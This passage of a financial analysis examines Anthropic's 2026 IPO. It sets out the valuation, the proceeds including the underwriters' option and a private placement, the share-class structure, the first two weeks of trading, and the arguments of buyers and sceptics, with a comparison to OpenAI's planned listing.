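| Valuation | – | $1.26tn to $1.4tn | About $1.5tn |

These valuations are fully diluted, meaning they count stock options and unvested share awards as if they were already shares. Excluding them, Parekh puts the top of the roadshow range at about $1 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion.

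The final price was 6% above the top of the range, and Anthropic sold 19% more shares than planned. Extra supply normally lowers a price, so raising both is good evidence of strong demand. But the $1.5 trillion valuation was a quarter below the one people had discussed in September, and a cautious range is easier to beat. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, so the $83 share price valued the company at between 18 and 19 times that figure, a lower multiple than private investors had paid in May.

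### How much the sale raised

The widely reported $81.3 billion is the number of shares in the 18 November announcement by Anthropic (2026) multiplied by the price:

980,000,000 × $83 = $81.34 billion

The final total was higher. The underwriters had 30 days to buy another 147 million shares at the offer price, and they had bought all of them by the time the sale closed. Seven companies also bought a separate class of shares at the same price in a private placement. Anthropic's closing announcement (2026) gives the full count.

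| | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by Anthropic in the original offering | 956,351,354 | $79.38bn |
| Sold by existing shareholders | 23,648,646 | $1.96bn |
| **Original offering** | **980,000,000** | **$81.34bn** |
| Underwriters' option | 147,000,000 | $12.20bn |
| **Whole IPO** | **1,127,000,000** | **$93.54bn** |
| Private placement | 313,253,007 | $26.00bn |
| **Everything** | **1,440,253,007** | **$119.54bn** |

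The IPO was the largest on record, with or without the underwriters' option. SpaceX had raised $75 billion, or about $86 billion including its option.

Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, and existing shareholders received $1.96 billion for the stock they sold. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares in the offering, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). The underwriters' fee was about $550 million. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026) reports that this was 0.676% of the original offering, one of the two lowest percentages that Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, has seen.

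The new money roughly equals one year of the compute bills Anthropic has contracted to pay from late 2027 to 2030. It also brings the total Anthropic has raised from investors to about $259 billion, up from about $141 billion. Annualized third-quarter revenue per dollar raised therefore falls from 48 cents to 26 cents, back within OpenAI's range of 22 to 38 cents. The drop comes entirely from money that Anthropic had not yet spent.

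### What the buyers received

The public bought Class A shares, which carry votes but very little control. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they can win an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposes them. A trust elects most of the directors. The companies in the private placement received Class N shares, which have no votes and turn into Class A shares when their owners sell them.

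This is a drawback for an investor who cares about efficiency. If Anthropic started to spend recklessly, outside shareholders could complain or sell, but they couldn't replace the board, so they have to trust the founders to stay careful with money.

### Who bought

The buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of TSMC, which manufactures chips for several of the others. Tully also names Amazon, which isn't on Anthropic's list.

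These seven companies supplied more than a fifth of the money, but their purchase is little evidence of whether $83 was a fair price. They had agreed before the roadshow began to spend $26 billion at whatever the IPO price turned out to be. They also sell chips, memory or computing to AI companies, so they gain when Anthropic spends more, while an investor hoping for a frugal Anthropic would want it to spend less.

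*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the shares for individuals, compared with the 5% to 10% that Parekh calls typical. If individuals received the full 20% of the original offering, they bought about $16.3 billion of stock.

Anthropic didn't apply the usual 180-day ban on selling to all its existing shareholders. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Ritter told Tully that this extra supply might make early trading smoother, but trading was rough over the next two weeks.

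### The first two weeks of trading

| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | About $89 | +7% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | –1% |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | –11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |

At the opening price Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, the figure that investors had rejected weeks earlier. By the end of the day the shares had lost more than a third of their opening gain. Ritter still calculated that Anthropic had left about $20 billion "on the table", the most of any IPO. This is the gap between the first day's close and the offer price, multiplied by all the shares sold:

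($97.17 − $83) × 1.44 billion shares ≈ $20.4 billion

The calculation depends heavily on using the first day's closing price. Five days later the shares were trading below $83, and by the same logic Anthropic had overcharged its buyers.

Much of the early fall in Anthropic's share price had little to do with the company. Technology shares were already falling before the listing, and on 20 November Nvidia lost about 14% and AMD about 13%, while Anthropic lost 8.5%, according to Singh's *Anthropic's $83 IPO*. But Anthropic also missed a rally in AI shares the following Monday. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the shares closed below the offer price the next day, after trading as low as $75.61.

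The shares recovered even faster. On 30 November they rose 15.9% and closed above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes the same day. Funds that copy an index have to buy what is in it, and the research firm Intropic had estimated that they could take up to 30% of the shares on offer. Their buying probably contributed to the rise, although the shares had already begun to recover.

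Sina Finance's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) adds that only a small part of Anthropic's stock was available to trade, which magnified the price swings. The 1.127 billion shares in the IPO were about 6% of the fully diluted total. By 3 December, some 2.3 billion shares had traded at an average price of about $96, so most people who had bought since the listing were probably in profit. The stock did not close above its first-day opening price until 2 December.

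On 4 December the shares reached $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

The price rose 64% between the low of 25 November and the record close of 3 December. Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts in that time, so investors can't have been reacting to fresh evidence about its costs.

### Why people bought

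Growth was the most common reason. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, attributes the high price to demand for Claude and Claude Code. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, points out that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Terrats argues that companies making specialized tools for lawyers, accountants and programmers will need more of the underlying model as they grow. His company builds its products on Claude, so he isn't neutral, but the customer numbers come from the prospectus.

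Others bought shares for a chance to own part of one of the few eventual winners in AI. Terrats defends the purchase for people who believe Anthropic will be one of those winners. A Bloomberg column published by Advisor Perspectives as *The Anthropic IPO Is Spreading a Case of FOMO. Ignore It* (2026) describes a gloomier version of the argument, in which AI wrecks whole industries and it would be foolish not to own part of a company that survives. This is a loose bet on technical leadership, since it requires only that Claude remain among the best models.

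Anthropic's own pitch also emphasized the long term. In the roadshow video, Dario Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said the company had to manage the technology's risks and run a viable business. A viable business needs some control over costs, but committing to run one is a much weaker claim than promising to do more with less.

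Scarcity mattered too. Terrats calls Anthropic the first company focused purely on AI models whose shares ordinary investors could buy. In the week of the listing, Sam Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Altman had an interest in saying so because OpenAI had yet to sell its shares, but the first day's opening price supports his claim. Index funds are the extreme case, because they buy shares regardless of a company's growth or costs.

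Efficiency had the least visible support. Anthropic advertised its gain in compute efficiency on its IPO website, and in October Jay Goldberg of Seaport had praised its use of capital more clearly than any other analyst. But when Goldberg formally began covering the shares, he gave them no rating or target price, so he was not telling clients to buy.

Other analysts were keener. Needham recommended the shares with a target of $150, and the average target across five buy recommendations was about $116 on the first day of trading. Canaccord set a target of $135, according to *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026), and Oppenheimer and Wedbush were also positive. None of these firms was among the 22 banks that handled the offering, which makes their enthusiasm a little more credible. But by 3 December the price had passed the $116 average,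 so much of the gain those analysts expected had already happened.

### Who warned against the price

The investors who had pushed for a valuation near $1 trillion were the most important sceptics, because they could withhold their money. They got the valuation range lowered from the level discussed in September, but not by as much as they wanted.

After the shares fell below $83, Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management said the IPO "probably came in overpriced", like most others. Callie Cox of the investment adviser Plancorp had warned on the first day that popular IPOs rarely do well straight away. Terrats cites a count that supports them, in which 11 of the 15 largest US IPOs since 2006 were below their offer price after a year. The count is some evidence of how banks price large offerings, but fifteen companies is a small sample, and few of them were growing nearly as fast as Anthropic.

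Lange (2026), in *The All-In Podcast Flags Red Flags in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the podcast's hosts questioned figures in Anthropic's investor presentation and thought the valuation was demanding for first-day buyers. Terrats concedes that nearly a quarter of revenue comes from two customers and that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. These weaknesses are stronger objections than a general dislike of popular IPOs, because Anthropic's own compute contracts are so long.

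Slowing growth also worried some investors. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX had a related concern, that a slowdown in data centre construction could limit how fast Anthropic develops. She feared that Anthropic would have too little compute, which is unlikely to be the complaint of an investor who bought the shares for the company's restraint in spending.

*Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) linked the fall of 20 November to growing scepticism about the economics of AI. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei to warn that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The price swings of the next two weeks bore out her warning about volatility, at least for Anthropic's own shares.

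### OpenAI's listing and the expectation of January

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan, who gives no reason for the wait. OpenAI's large losses could explain it, since a company might want better results before it publishes its accounts. But they could just as easily be a reason to hurry, because a company that loses billions of dollars a quarter needs new money sooner. Without a statement from OpenAI, the date is poor evidence that investors had turned against its spending.

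Anthropic's sale gives OpenAI a benchmark for its own valuation. Anthropic's buyers paid 18.5 times run-rate revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion would make it worth roughly $925 billion, a little more than in March. If OpenAI counted sales through cloud partners as Anthropic does, the same multiple would value it at about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI might have to accept a lower valuation because it has been growing more slowly than Anthropic.

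In January, CNBC expected Anthropic to gain if investors came to want efficiency. Anthropic did gain, but by November it was offering investors scale too, with $895.4 billion of commitments and $26 billion from companies that profit from AI spending. Investors who bought the stock talked mostly about growth and the shortage of AI shares. Efficiency may still have helped, since a company spending two dollars for every dollar of revenue might not have been able to sell $119.5 billion of stock in a falling market.

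OpenAI's own IPO would be a better test of how much efficiency matters. If investors pay a similar multiple of revenue for a company with much larger losses, Anthropic's lower costs probably added little to its price. If they demand a large discount that slower growth can't explain, CNBC's expectation will look much more plausible than it did in November 2026.
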